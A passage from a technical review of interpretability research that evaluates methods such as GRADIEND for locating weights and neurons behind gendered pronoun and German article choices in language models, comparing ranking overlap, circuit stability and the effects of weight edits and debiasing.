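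The score counts all the kept directions equally, even if one accounts for most of the gradient. It also favours attention heads over MLP matrices. The squared entries of the kept directions always add up to $\rho$, and this total is spread over about 1.2 million weights in an attention block but 4.7 million in an MLP block. If the two blocks have the same consistency and $\rho$, the attention heads will score on average four times as high as the MLP matrices.

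### How well it ranks heads for gender

Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on attention heads only. They replaced the activations of the highest-ranked heads with those from a contrasting prompt, such as "The man wished that", and measured how much of the original difference in the model's preference remained. If the ranking is good, replacing only a few heads removes most of the difference.

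On the occupation task, spectral circuit analysis with up to ten heads removed more of the difference than three versions of edge attribution patching, a standard method that multiplies gradients by the change in activation between two contrasting prompts.

It did less well on the other gender task, which uses names ("After the long meeting, Ronald said that") and is therefore closer to GRADIEND's data. It needed about 20 to 40 heads to remove 80% of the difference, while the two versions of edge attribution patching that use integrated gradients needed 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, it removed half or slightly more of the difference with the first 5 to 10 heads on both gender tasks, then removed little more until 30 to 50 heads were included.

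Zhang and colleagues also ranked the heads by two simpler summaries of the same gradients. Ranking by magnitude, the average squared length of a head's gradient, did little better than a random order on the occupation task. Ranking by direction, which measures how consistently a head's gradients align across instances, was no better than random over most of the range and sometimes worse.

This is a poor result for plain gradients as a way to rank heads, but it doesn't carry over directly to single weights. The magnitude score adds up the squares of 98,304 gradient entries, so a few important weights in a head can have little effect on the total. The test also replaces activations instead of changing weights. Suppose a head pushes the model towards "she" by the same amount after "photographer" and after "man". Replacing its activations would have no effect on the pronoun, but changing its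 weights might have a large one, and gradient magnitude would correctly give the head a high score.

### How much rewording changes the gradient

The nearest thing to weight-level evidence comes from two checks that Zhang and colleagues ran on the gradients themselves. One compares the average distance between the gradients for paraphrases of the same prompt with the average distance between different prompts. The other looks at each weight separately and measures how often its gradient has the same sign across the five paraphrases:

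$$\text{sign agreement} = \left|\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{sign}(g_{i,j})\right|$$

This is 1 if all five signs match, 0.6 if they split four to one, and 0.2 if they split three to two. Random signs would average 0.375. The table shows averages over all weights and instances in GPT-2 small, with two tasks unrelated to gender for comparison.

| Task | Distance between paraphrases | Distance between prompts | Sign agreement |
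|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and pronoun | 0.236 | 0.813 | 0.685 |
| Name and pronoun | 0.226 | 0.851 | 0.703 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.119 | 0.899 | 0.765 |
| Indirect object | 0.434 | 0.765 | 0.616 |

On both gender tasks, the sign of a weight's gradient is consistent across paraphrases well above chance. For a typical weight, the sign is the same in at least four of the five paraphrases, so rewording a prompt usually doesn't change it.

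High sign agreement is much easier to achieve than high overlap between top-ranked weights. Sign agreement counts every weight equally, whatever the size of its gradient, and doesn't measure whether the largest gradients stay the largest. The paraphrases are also mild, since they share the occupation or name, the last word and the two target words, and many differ only by an added phrase. "Is" and "are" produce even higher agreement, so the figures aren't evidence of anything specific to gender.

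Changing the name or occupation seems to change the gradient more than changing the wording does. For the name task, gradients from different prompts are nearly four times as far apart as gradients from paraphrases. Part of this gap may arise simply because some prompts have "he" as the right answer and others "she", which can reverse the sign of the whole gradient. Comparing only names of one gender would show how much of the gap is due to the names themselves.

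Signs are less consistent in Pythia-160M, where about 80% of the weights have a sign agreement near 0.38, almost exactly what random signs would produce. A minority of weights reach 0.9 or more. A ranking that selects this minority could still be stable, but nobody has checked whether the same weights show high agreement under a different set of paraphrases.

### Accuracy with more or fewer paraphrases

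Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15, and the accuracy of the ranking hardly changed. They used indirect object identification, a task in which one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. Other researchers had already identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that handle the task, so Zhang and colleagues could check their ranking against those heads.

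The main measure, mean average precision, would be 1 if the 26 heads filled the top 26 places and about 0.18 if the order were random. It ranged from 0.651 with 15 paraphrases to 0.677 with two. More paraphrases didn't help, which is odd if they are meant to average out noise, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

This shows that the accuracy is stable, but not that separate sets of paraphrases produce the same ranking. With five paraphrases, about nine of the ten highest-ranked heads were among the known 26, but two top-ten lists could each contain nine known heads without sharing any. The sets of paraphrases also probably overlapped. Each prompt had only 15 paraphrases, so a set of 12 and a set of 10 must share at least seven.

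A real test of agreement would be to split the 15 paraphrases into three sets of five and compare the top heads from each. The name task, which has 18 base sentences with five paraphrases each, would allow a similar test for gender. Researchers could divide the paraphrases into two halves with no wording in common, rank the individual weights in each half, and count how many top-ranked weights appear in both.

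### Gender neurons in two datasets

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* allows a comparison across datasets because it applies the same rule for selecting neurons to two collections of sentences. The rule uses activations instead of gradients, and selects neurons whose activations are clearly higher for one of three categories (feminine, masculine or neutral) than for the other two.

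GCGender has 4,176 sentences about people, with adjectives that carry gender stereotypes. InclusiveGender has 25,800 sentences, each with a gendered or neutral term, such as "ad-woman" or "ad-person", and a matching pronoun. The table shows where the selected neurons are.

| | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layers 26 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
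| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |

In Llama 3.1, the share of gender-related neurons in the last six layers more than triples with the other dataset. An even spread over the model's 32 layers would put 19% there, so a researcher would conclude that the final layers matter either little or a lot for gender, depending on the dataset. Qwen 2.5 is more consistent, with most of its gender-related neurons in the early layers with both datasets.

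The result for Llama is probably based on very few neurons. The study reports that the rule selected hardly any with GCGender, and the four percentages are consistent with a total of 73. GCGender also has about a sixth as many sentences in each category, and the study notes that smaller training sets make the selection noisier.

The datasets differ in size and in the senses of gender they cover. InclusiveGender deals mostly with lexical gender and pronouns, whereas GCGender adds stereotyped adjectives. A reliable method could therefore reasonably find different neurons for each. To tell whether a difference came from the sense of gender or from an unreliable method, the study would have had to split one dataset in half and compare the neurons from each half.

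The selection rule can affect where neurons are found even more than the data does. LAPE, a competing method, selects neurons that are active mainly for one category. For Qwen 2.5 and GCGender, 41.9% of the neurons it selected were in layers 16 to 25, compared with 1.9% of those selected by the study's own rule.

Shares by layer are also a very loose measure of agreement. Two sets of neurons could have identical shares in every layer and no neurons in common, so Qwen's consistency doesn't show that the rule found the same neurons twice.

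### Circuits that depend on the prompt

Research on circuits gives the strongest reason to doubt that a ranking would survive new wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs, and identified a circuit for each one. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

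Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because the task can be phrased in endless ways. Zhang and colleagues claim that paraphrases share a few main directions. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the two studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the paraphrases before looking for common structure, so they were unlikely to detect any mechanism specific to particular wordings.

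Averaging doesn't guarantee a stable result. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits for whole datasets, not single sentences, and still found them highly unstable under nearly all the kinds of change they studied, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different settings of the method. They didn't paraphrase the singular and plural verb task, where Wu and colleagues found two groups with almost no overlap.

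A stable average can hide separate mechanisms. Suppose half the sentences in a corpus depend on one set of weights and the other half on another. A ranking from the whole corpus will include weights from both sets, and a new sample will reproduce it almost exactly as long as the mix of sentences stays the same. GENTER's templates come from ordinary fiction and vary a great deal, so GRADIEND could easily produce a stable ranking that combines separate mechanisms. Researchers could check for this by grouping the sentences according to their gradients and ranking the weights separately for each group.

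Some of the instability comes from the models and some from the methods. Méloux and colleagues separated the two by calculating the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual sentences from the indirect object task, without gradient approximation. The effects still varied widely from sentence to sentence. Gradient approximations added noise, and the cutoff for including a connection meant that small changes in the scores produced different circuits. With a cutoff at the top 1,000 weights, small changes in the scores can likewise change which weights are selected.

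Wu and colleagues show that better scoring can remove part of this noise. The usual version of integrated gradients for circuits moves from one prompt to a contrasting one in small steps and gives the gradient at each step equal weight. Their method instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 1 entirely in the last of ten steps, and its gradient is 1 in that step and 0 in the others. The usual method gives it a score of 0.1, while theirs gives it the correct score of 1. Circuits found with the new scores overlapped across different samples of the same data at least as much as circuits found with the old scores, and often more. The new scores didn't remove the differences between templates.

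Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report results that matter especially for single weights. They extracted a circuit for each prompt in the indirect object task, along with the signals passed between its components. The circuits formed clear clusters by prompt structure, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. When they repeated the task in four languages, the model often reused the same components, but many signals were specific to one language.

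An attention head can therefore appear in the circuits for two prompts while doing something different in each. Comparing heads would show agreement in this case, but comparing weights might not, since the two signals could pass through different entries of the head's matrices. If the choice between "she" and "he" works similarly, overlap between heads or layers will tend to overstate how much two rankings of weights agree.

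## German articles: the same word in different grammatical roles

Drechsel and colleagues counted how many top-ranked weights two rankings share, but for German articles instead of English pronouns. German has six singular words for "the", and the choice among them depends on the noun's gender and case. Case reflects the noun's role in the sentence. The nominative marks the subject, the accusative the direct object, the dative the indirect object, and the genitive possession. Prepositions can also require a case. For example, *mit* ("with") requires the dative.

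| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The table has 12 gender-case cells but only six different words, and most of the words fill more than one cell. *Der* is masculine nominative in *der Löffel ist neu* (the spoon is new), feminine dative in *mit der Gabel* (with the fork) and feminine genitive in *die Farbe der Gabel* (the colour of the fork).

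German articles are a good test case because researchers can keep the two words fixed and vary the grammar. Replacing *der* with *die* can change the gender, from masculine nominative to feminine nominative, or the case, from feminine dative to feminine accusative. "He" and "she" don't allow this comparison because they differ grammatically only in gender.

### Two hypotheses

Drechsel and colleagues test two accounts of how a model chooses an article. According to the rule hypothesis, the model works out the noun's gender and case and uses them to select the article. According to the memorisation hypothesis, it has learned which articles tend to occur in which contexts, such as *der* before *Löffel*, without using the underlying rule.

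If a model follows grammatical rules, it should use different weights for a change of gender than for a change of case, even when both replace *der* with *die*. If it relies on surface associations, the same weights should appear in the rankings for both changes, because the words are the same.

Memorisation might not lead to shared weights, though, because a model that had memorised *der Löffel* and *mit der Gabel* as separate phrases could well store them in different places. The experiment is better at showing whether a ranking follows the words or the grammar than at detecting memorisation.

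### One GRADIEND for each change

Drechsel and colleagues trained a separate GRADIEND for each transition, meaning a pair of gender-case combinations that differ in gender or case but not both. Their main comparison covers 19 transitions in each of six models. For the transition between masculine and feminine nominative, a sentence about *der Löffel* has *der* as its factual target and *die* as its counterfactual target, and a sentence about *die Gabel* has the reverse. The encoder receives the counterfactual gradient, and the decoder learns to output the gradient difference.

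Training also includes sentences from the other ten cells as "identity pairs". In these, the factual and counterfactual targets are the same word, so the gradient difference is zero. Drechsel and colleagues describe this as a constraint against changing anything outside the two chosen cells.

The constraint only trains the decoder to output no update when the encoder receives a gradient from another cell. Training does not penalise the effects of the *der*-to-*die* update on other cells once it is added to the model's weights, so even a perfectly trained GRADIEND could produce an edit that affects every cell.

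The sentences come from German Wikipedia, with about 16,000 to 61,000 per cell. The program spaCy labelled the gender and case of each article. Drechsel and colleagues checked 20 sentences per cell by hand and found that 199 of the 240 (about 83%) had the right label. The main problem was the genitive *des*, where seven of the 23 articles that spaCy had labelled masculine were neuter. Mixing the two genders could make their rankings look more alike than they are. The labels for *der* were much more accurate, with only 4 of 73 articles in the wrong cell, although a few more weren't singular articles.

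Four of the six models are German: GermanBERT (109 million weights), GermanGPT-2 (124 million), GBERT (336 million) and ModernGBERT (1.06 billion). EuroBERT (212 million) and Llama 3.2 3B (3.2 billion) are multilingual.

The classifier added to the two left-to-right models, GermanGPT-2 and Llama, chooses among the six articles by averaging the final vectors for the first tokens after the gap, three for GermanGPT-2 and five for Llama. Drechsel and colleagues kept the model's own weights fixed while training it, and they concede that its accuracy is not very good for a choice between only six words.

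### How much the rankings overlap

For each pair of articles, Drechsel and colleagues compared the top 1,000 weights of all the transitions that swap those two words. The table gives the highest overlap in each group.

| Articles | Pairs of rankings compared | GermanBERT | Llama | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| der / die | 10 | 73.4% | 91.7% | 84.0% |
| der / dem | 3 | 92.1% | 82.1% | 89.9% |
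| der / des | 3 | 80.2% | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| das / die | 1 | 63.5% | 88.1% | 75.6% |
| das / dem | 1 | 56.3% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| das / des | 1 | 73.5% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| dem / des | 1 | 78.5% | 87.2% | 80.4% |
| Control group | 6 | 27.4% | 48.2% | 38.9% |

Across the seven article groups, the figures average 74% for GermanBERT and 87% for Llama. Both averages are far above the figures for the control group, which contains transitions between different pairs of articles.

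Reporting only the highest overlap probably inflates the figures for the larger groups. The three groups with several pairs average 85%, while the four with only one pair average 77%. Even 77% is about twice the control group's figure.

Drechsel and Herbold repeated the comparison in a multilingual BERT, averaging over three successful runs for each transition. German transitions with the same articles again overlapped more than others, so the pattern also doesn't depend on choosing the best training run.

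### Separating the words from the grammar

High overlap in some of these groups is compatible with either hypothesis. Both transitions in the *das*/*die* group switch between neuter and feminine, one in the nominative and one in the accusative. A model with a general rule for gender would presumably use many of the same weights for both. To tell the hypotheses apart, a comparison has to change either the words or the grammar while keeping the other the same.

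| Rankings compared | Same words? | Same grammatical change? | Average overlap across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine/neuter in the nominative and in the accusative | Yes (*die*/*das*) | Yes | 75.6% |
| Masculine/feminine in the nominative, and accusative/dative in the feminine | Yes (*der*/*die*) | No | No more than 84.0% |
| Feminine/neuter in the accusative (*die*/*das*) and in the dative (*der*/*dem*) | No | Yes | No more than 38.9% |

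The control group also provides the last comparison. Its four transitions connect *die*, *der*, *das* and *dem* in a square. Four of the six possible pairs of transitions share one article, as *die*/*das* and *die*/*der* do. The other two pairs share no article but involve the same grammatical change, either between feminine and neuter or between accusative and dative.

A general rule for gender or case should produce high overlap in those two pairs. Their overlap is at most 27.4% in GermanBERT and 48.2% in Llama, the group's maximums. This is fairly strong evidence that GRADIEND's rankings reflect the words more than the grammar.

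However, the control group isn't a clean null comparison. If the rankings depend on the words, two transitions that share an article should overlap more than two that don't, so the maximum probably comes from a pair that shares one. Transitions with no article in common might overlap much less than 38.9%.

For the middle row, which keeps the words and changes the grammar, the highest overlap in the group is only an upper limit. Drechsel and colleagues report that overlap stays high between the nominative gender change and two feminine case changes. But all three rankings use the same feminine nominative sentences, which may account for some of the agreement. The pair in the table would be a better test because it has no cell in common.

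A simple rule could also explain much of the overlap in the *der*/*die* group. Feminine nouns take *die* in the nominative and accusative and *der* in the dative and genitive, so a model needs only two categories for the four feminine cases. Four of the five transitions in the group switch between these two categories, and a model that had learned the rule this way should use the same weights for all four. The fifth transition, from masculine to feminine, requires something different.

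### What the edits change

Drechsel and colleagues also added GRADIEND's updates to the models' weights and measured how the probability of each article changed. They used the full update, not just the top 1,000 weights.

They distinguish three possible results, which the change from *der* to *die* in the nominative illustrates:

- A local rule would affect only masculine nominative sentences, such as *der Löffel ist neu*.
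- A general rule would make masculine nouns behave like feminine ones in every case, so *mit dem Löffel* would become *mit der Löffel*.
- Spillover would replace *der* with *die* wherever *der* occurs, including in *mit der Gabel*, where the noun is already feminine.

A large enough update can shift any probability by damaging the model. To avoid this, Drechsel and colleagues kept only updates that preserved at least 99% of the model's performance on 9,570 news sentences without articles or third-person pronouns. Among those updates, they chose the one that most increased the probability of the new article. The edits lowered GermanBERT's score on a benchmark of 29 German language tasks only slightly, from 70.7 to between 70.1 and 70.2.

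The next table shows how many percentage points some of these updates added to the probability of the new article. *Der* is the correct word in all three columns, and an asterisk marks the cell used in training.

| Model | Update | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | *der* to *die*, by gender in the nominative | 0.04* | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GermanBERT | *der* to *die*, from genitive to accusative | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.85* |
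| GermanBERT | *der* to *des*, by gender in the genitive | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.70* |
| EuroBERT | *der* to *die*, by gender in the nominative | 7.36* | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| ModernGBERT | *der* to *die*, by gender in the nominative | 10.67* | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| ModernGBERT | *der* to *dem*, by gender in the dative | 7.15 | 27.06* | 2.17 |
| Llama | *der* to *die*, by gender in the nominative | 0.03* | 0.02 | 0.00 |

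Most of the changes are tiny. Drechsel and colleagues report 126 changes for sentences with *der* across the six models, and 100 of them are below one percentage point. ModernGBERT accounts for 15 of the other 26. Most cells have thousands of test sentences, so even a change of a few hundredths of a point can be statistically significant, and significance is therefore little evidence that anyone would notice the edit.

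The effects spread, and the amount varies greatly. In ModernGBERT, the update for the nominative raised the probability of *die* by 10.7 points in masculine nominative sentences and by 7.3 points in feminine dative ones. In EuroBERT, the increases were 7.4 and 0.5 points. GermanBERT's update from genitive to accusative also raised the probability of *die* in the feminine dative, as the compact rule for feminine nouns would predict. But no rule about case explains its effect in the masculine nominative, because feminine nouns already take *die* in the nominative.

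The results of the reverse update, from *die* to *der* in the nominative, conflict most clearly with a general rule. In five of the six models, the update raised the probability of *der* in the feminine dative and genitive. If it had made feminine nouns behave like masculine ones, that probability would have fallen, because *mit der Gabel* would become *mit dem Gabel*. The update seems to favour the word *der* even where masculine gender would require a different word.

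Other effects partly fit the general rule. The same update made *des* more likely in the masculine genitive, where it is the correct article, but also in the neuter genitive, which a change from feminine to masculine does not explain. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the edits combine grammatical generalisation with effects tied to particular words.

Even this mixture is hard to interpret, because an update that simply favours one word raises its probability more in sentences where it was already a plausible alternative. For example, adding 1 to a word's score raises its probability from 10% to about 23%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

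This could explain a strange result in ModernGBERT. An update trained on the change from *der* to *dem* in the masculine raised the probability of *dem* by 6.9 points in masculine nominative sentences but by 7.2 points in feminine dative ones, which were not part of the transition. In the feminine dative, *dem* fits the case but not the noun's gender. An update that favoured *dem* regardless of grammar could raise its probability more there, because the model's existing knowledge of case would already make *dem* a likely candidate.

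### A rule-following model could give the same result

The main weakness in the argument for memorisation is that a model may choose an article by rule and then produce it with shared weights. Suppose a model works out gender and case perfectly in its middle layers, looks up the correct article, and passes it to its last layers. Every change from *der* to *die* would go through the weights that raise one word's score and lower the other's. Those weights would rank highly whether the change began with gender or with case, so the rankings would overlap heavily even though the model had memorised nothing.

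GRADIEND's scoring makes this more likely. As with English pronouns, ranking weights by $W_d$ favours those that push towards the same word in every sentence, while the effects of weights that respond to gender or case cancel out. The identity pairs don't help, because their ideal encoded value is zero, which removes $W_d$ from the calculation. They only shrink $b_d$, which contains the part that depends on the cell.

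Ranking the weights by $W_d$ is therefore a poor way to find a rule, even if the model has one. Drechsel and colleagues could check this by ranking them by $b_d$ instead, although a GRADIEND trained without identity pairs would give a clearer signal.

Shared embeddings may add to the problem in GermanBERT. If its top 1,000 weights came entirely from the embedding rows for the two articles, random selections from those rows would overlap by about 65%, as with "she" and "he". The overlap for GermanBERT's article groups ranges from 56% to 92%.

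Llama's gradients come from the added classifier, not from the model's usual output matrix, so its high overlap must have another cause. The classifier can have a similar effect, because all the *der*/*die* transitions use it to compare the same two words, so the same weights just before it are likely to matter each time. GermanGPT-2, the other model with an added classifier, has the highest average overlap of the six models, at 89%, and Llama has the second highest.

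The encoder results are ambiguous in the same way. In the models that read in both directions, an encoder trained on one *der*/*die* transition often gives the same encoded value to the same swap in other cells. Drechsel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't separate the cells clearly. But the encoder may only be recognising the target word, as with "she" and "he".

Llama is a partial exception to the pattern of spread. It was the only model in which the update from *die* to *der* did not raise the probability of *der* in the feminine dative and genitive, and Drechsel and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise less. One model is weak evidence for a trend, especially since the edits hardly affected Llama. Its update from *der* to *die* raised the probability of *die* by 0.03 points in the trained cell and 0.02 points in the feminine dative, so the effect spread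 more, relative to its size in the trained cell, than in EuroBERT. Relative to the variation between sentences, the effect was also slightly larger on the neutral news text (0.12) than in the trained cell (0.10). Llama's encoders were also less accurate than GermanBERT's, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 compared with 0.91 to 0.98.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a purely rule-based account is probably insufficient and that memorisation plays at least some part. The first claim is reasonable if "rule-based" means that each grammatical change has its own weights. The evidence for memorisation is much weaker, because none of the measurements distinguishes a memorised context from a shared final step. In discussing the study's limits, they make the stronger claim that if such a regular system is not learned through rules, more complex ones aren't either, but this doesn't follow from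 results on six words.

Invented nouns would give a more direct test. A model could read *Das ist ein neuer Blorp*, where the ending of *neuer* marks the noun as masculine, and then fill the gap in *mit ___ Blorp*. The correct answer is *dem*, a pairing the model can't have memorised. Drechsel and colleagues mention earlier research with invented words in which even strong models generalised unevenly, but they did not test articles this way.

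### Whether different kinds of agreement share units

If models have general machinery for agreement, it should also be active in constructions that use different words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion weights. It used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Each pair contains a correct sentence and a slightly different incorrect one.

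Their units are individual entries of each layer's output vectors, which are activations rather than weights. For each phenomenon, they compared the size of every unit's activation at the end of the correct and incorrect sentences, and kept the 1% of units with the clearest difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, that is about 860 units.

They also estimated the highest overlap they could expect by splitting the 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon in half and selecting units from each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they used only correct sentences and randomly labelled half of them incorrect. The overlap was then 1%, as expected by chance. The selected units therefore reflect something consistent about each phenomenon.

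The three kinds of agreement that stood out were determiner-noun agreement (as in "this book" and "these books"), subject-verb agreement (as in "the keys are"), and anaphor agreement (as in "himself" and "herself").

| | Overlap within the same kind of agreement |
|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9% |
| Subject-verb | 40.3% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% |

The average overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement, but only 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category within the models. They found no units that handle grammar in general, and no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

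The title of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' paper overstates the sharing, since more than three quarters of the selected units differ between one kind of agreement and another. As a control, they also replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd in meaning but left it grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore simply respond to a word that doesn't fit.

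Switching units off gave mixed evidence that the models rely on them. Setting the top 1% of units for a phenomenon to zero lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 percentage points (from 0.8 in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma), compared with 1.7 for random units. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead set the units to an average activation, the drops were 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones.

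They found a similar pattern in Gemma for Russian and Chinese. The Russian sentences are the closest to the German study because they test agreement in gender and case as well as number. Anaphor agreement and agreement within noun phrases were two of the three Russian categories whose units differed most from those of other categories. Agreement units also overlapped between languages, by 10% for Russian and English and 2% for Chinese and English. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

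Sharing of units across constructions and languages is harder to attribute to particular output words than the overlap between German articles. It suggests that models have some machinery for agreement that isn't tied to individual words, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But thousands of weights contribute to each unit in a layer's output, so two constructions could use the same unit through different weights. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also switched off the units for one phenomenon at a time and tested that phenomenon. Switching off only the units that two kinds of agreement share, then testing both, would show whether the models depend on those shared units.

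## Whether changing the located weights changes gendered behaviour

A high importance score doesn't prove that the model relies on a weight to choose between "she" and "he". The effect of a large change to 1,000 high-scoring weights may also differ from what their separate scores predict. In the enlarged toy model, the separate scores understated the effect of deleting two weights together.

The way to find out is to change the weights and run the model again. Three tests cover different parts of the claim:

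- Necessity: remove the located weights, for example by setting them to zero. If the model needs them, its preference for "she" after "Alice" should weaken.
- Sufficiency: change only the located weights. If they are enough, the model should start to write "he".
- Specificity: check what else changed. Predictions that have nothing to do with gender should stay the same.

Each test needs a comparison that changes an equal number of random weights in the same layers, since changing weights near the output can affect any prediction. The random weights should also be changed by about as much as the located ones.

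Removing a set of weights and editing it can give different results. If a model has two separate groups of weights that can each produce "she", removing just one group will have little effect, but editing just one might be enough to make the model produce "he".

### Rewriting models with GRADIEND

Drechsel and Herbold applied GRADIEND's update, $\alpha(h\,W_d + b_d)$, to each model using 15 values of the feature factor $h$ and 16 values of the learning rate $\alpha$. This produced 240 candidate versions per model.

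They compared the versions on 500 sentences that GPT-4o wrote around gender stereotypes, such as "My friend, [NAME], loves taking care of babies". For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of the names that could fill the gap, separately for female and male names. They also gave each version a language score, based on text without gendered words. For masked models, the score is the share of hidden words predicted correctly. For left-to-right models, it is $1/(1 + \text{perplexity})$, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

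The table compares each original model with the version that Drechsel and Herbold selected for a strong female bias.

| | Female names, original | Female names, rewritten | Male names, original | Male names, rewritten | Language score, original | Language score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 41.3% | 94.8% | 53.8% | 3.4% | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| BERT-large | 43.2% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 3.1% | 0.511 | 0.508 |
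| DistilBERT | 30.7% | 72.4% | 36.1% | 4.5% | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| RoBERTa | 55.5% | 98.0% | 40.4% | 1.6% | 0.573 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 | 2.8% | 27.0% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% | 5.0% | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 39.7% | 59.4% | 39.9% | 25.7% | 0.073 | 0.070 |

Editing the located weights changes BERT-base's gendered behaviour greatly and lowers its language score only slightly. The opposite edit works equally well, giving male names a probability of 94.0% with the same language score of 0.490. Both edits use the same learning rate and differ only in the sign of $h$, so the whole difference between their results comes from $W_d$.

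The result also eases the worry about shared embeddings. GRADIEND learned from pronouns, but this test measures names in sentences that contain neither "she" nor "he". Changing only the embedding rows for those two pronouns would scale the probability of every name by the same factor, leaving the balance between female and male names unchanged. The full update must therefore work through other weights too.

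In another test, Drechsel and Herbold had the four masked models predict whether a person with a given name is a "woman" or a "man". The results were much the same for names in GRADIEND's training data and names outside it, so the edits don't depend on particular names. The female- and male-biased versions of BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa leaned the intended way, but DistilBERT's male-biased version leaned female. RoBERTa's result is a little surprising because its encoder responds almost only to "she" and "he". It suggests that an update can have broader effects than the encoder's behaviour implies.

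The edits were less reliable in left-to-right models. The "male-biased" version of GPT-2 raised the probability of male names from 8.9% to 13.0%, but it raised the probability of female names more, from 2.8% to 12.3%, so it was much more balanced than the original.

### Debiasing, and what the bias tests measure

Drechsel and Herbold also chose a debiased version of each model, using a score that rewards a high language score, a high total probability for names, and a small gap between female and male names within each sentence. The chosen version isn't always balanced overall. The original instruction-tuned Llama gave female and male names almost the same average probability, but its debiased version gives female names 14.7% and male names 58.7%.

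They then ran two standard bias tests, StereoSet's stereotype score and SEAT, on all the versions and on models debiased by other methods. SEAT measures how closely a model's vectors for male and female terms align with those for stereotypical words, such as the names of professions. For each of the seven models, they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and averaged the ranks.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a competing method, trains a simple classifier to detect gender in a model's activations, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this many times. INLP does not change the model's weights, so it can be combined with GRADIEND.

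| | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GRADIEND, male-biased | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| GRADIEND, female-biased | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GRADIEND, debiased | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| INLP | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GRADIEND, debiased, with INLP | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

GRADIEND with INLP had the best mean rank. On average, it lowered StereoSet's language modelling score by 0.4 points, and scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, by 0.5 and 1.7. Mean ranks don't show how far apart the methods are, and the differences can be small. In BERT-base, GRADIEND alone moved StereoSet's stereotype score from 61.2 to 60.5. The ideal score is 50, and the margin of error is about 1.9 points.

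The deliberately biased versions also rank as less biased than the original models. On StereoSet, the female-biased versions rank as slightly less biased than the debiased ones. This is probably because the tests measure stereotypes rather than a general preference for one gender. For example, a test might have two items that ask a model to choose "she" or "he", one for "nurse" and one for "mechanic". A model that always chooses "she" gives one stereotypical answer and one anti-stereotypical answer, so it gets the ideal score of 50%. StereoSet's items are more varied, but a strong lean towards one gender could still hide or weaken the associations it measures.

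Other training can improve the scores too. Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned five of the models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a task that involves working out which noun a pronoun refers to. This fine-tuning alone generally reduced measured bias, except in DistilBERT and GPT-2. A better score is therefore poor evidence that an edit changed the right weights. The direct measurements of name probabilities are more convincing.

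### Why the full update doesn't test the top 1,000

GRADIEND's full update shows that the learned direction as a whole can change gendered output with limited damage to other predictions. It doesn't show that the 1,000 highest-ranked weights are sufficient, because nearly all the other weights changed too. It also doesn't show that those 1,000 weights are necessary, because Drechsel and Herbold didn't remove them. The same limits apply to the edits for German articles.

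A rough calculation shows how much the other weights could matter. For a small edit, each weight contributes its gradient multiplied by the change in the weight. If the decoder has learned the average gradient difference, the change is proportional to the gradient, so the contribution is proportional to the square of the weight's entry in $W_d$. The share of the effect that comes from the top 1,000 is then

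$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } 1{,}000} W_{d,i}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{d,i}^2}$$

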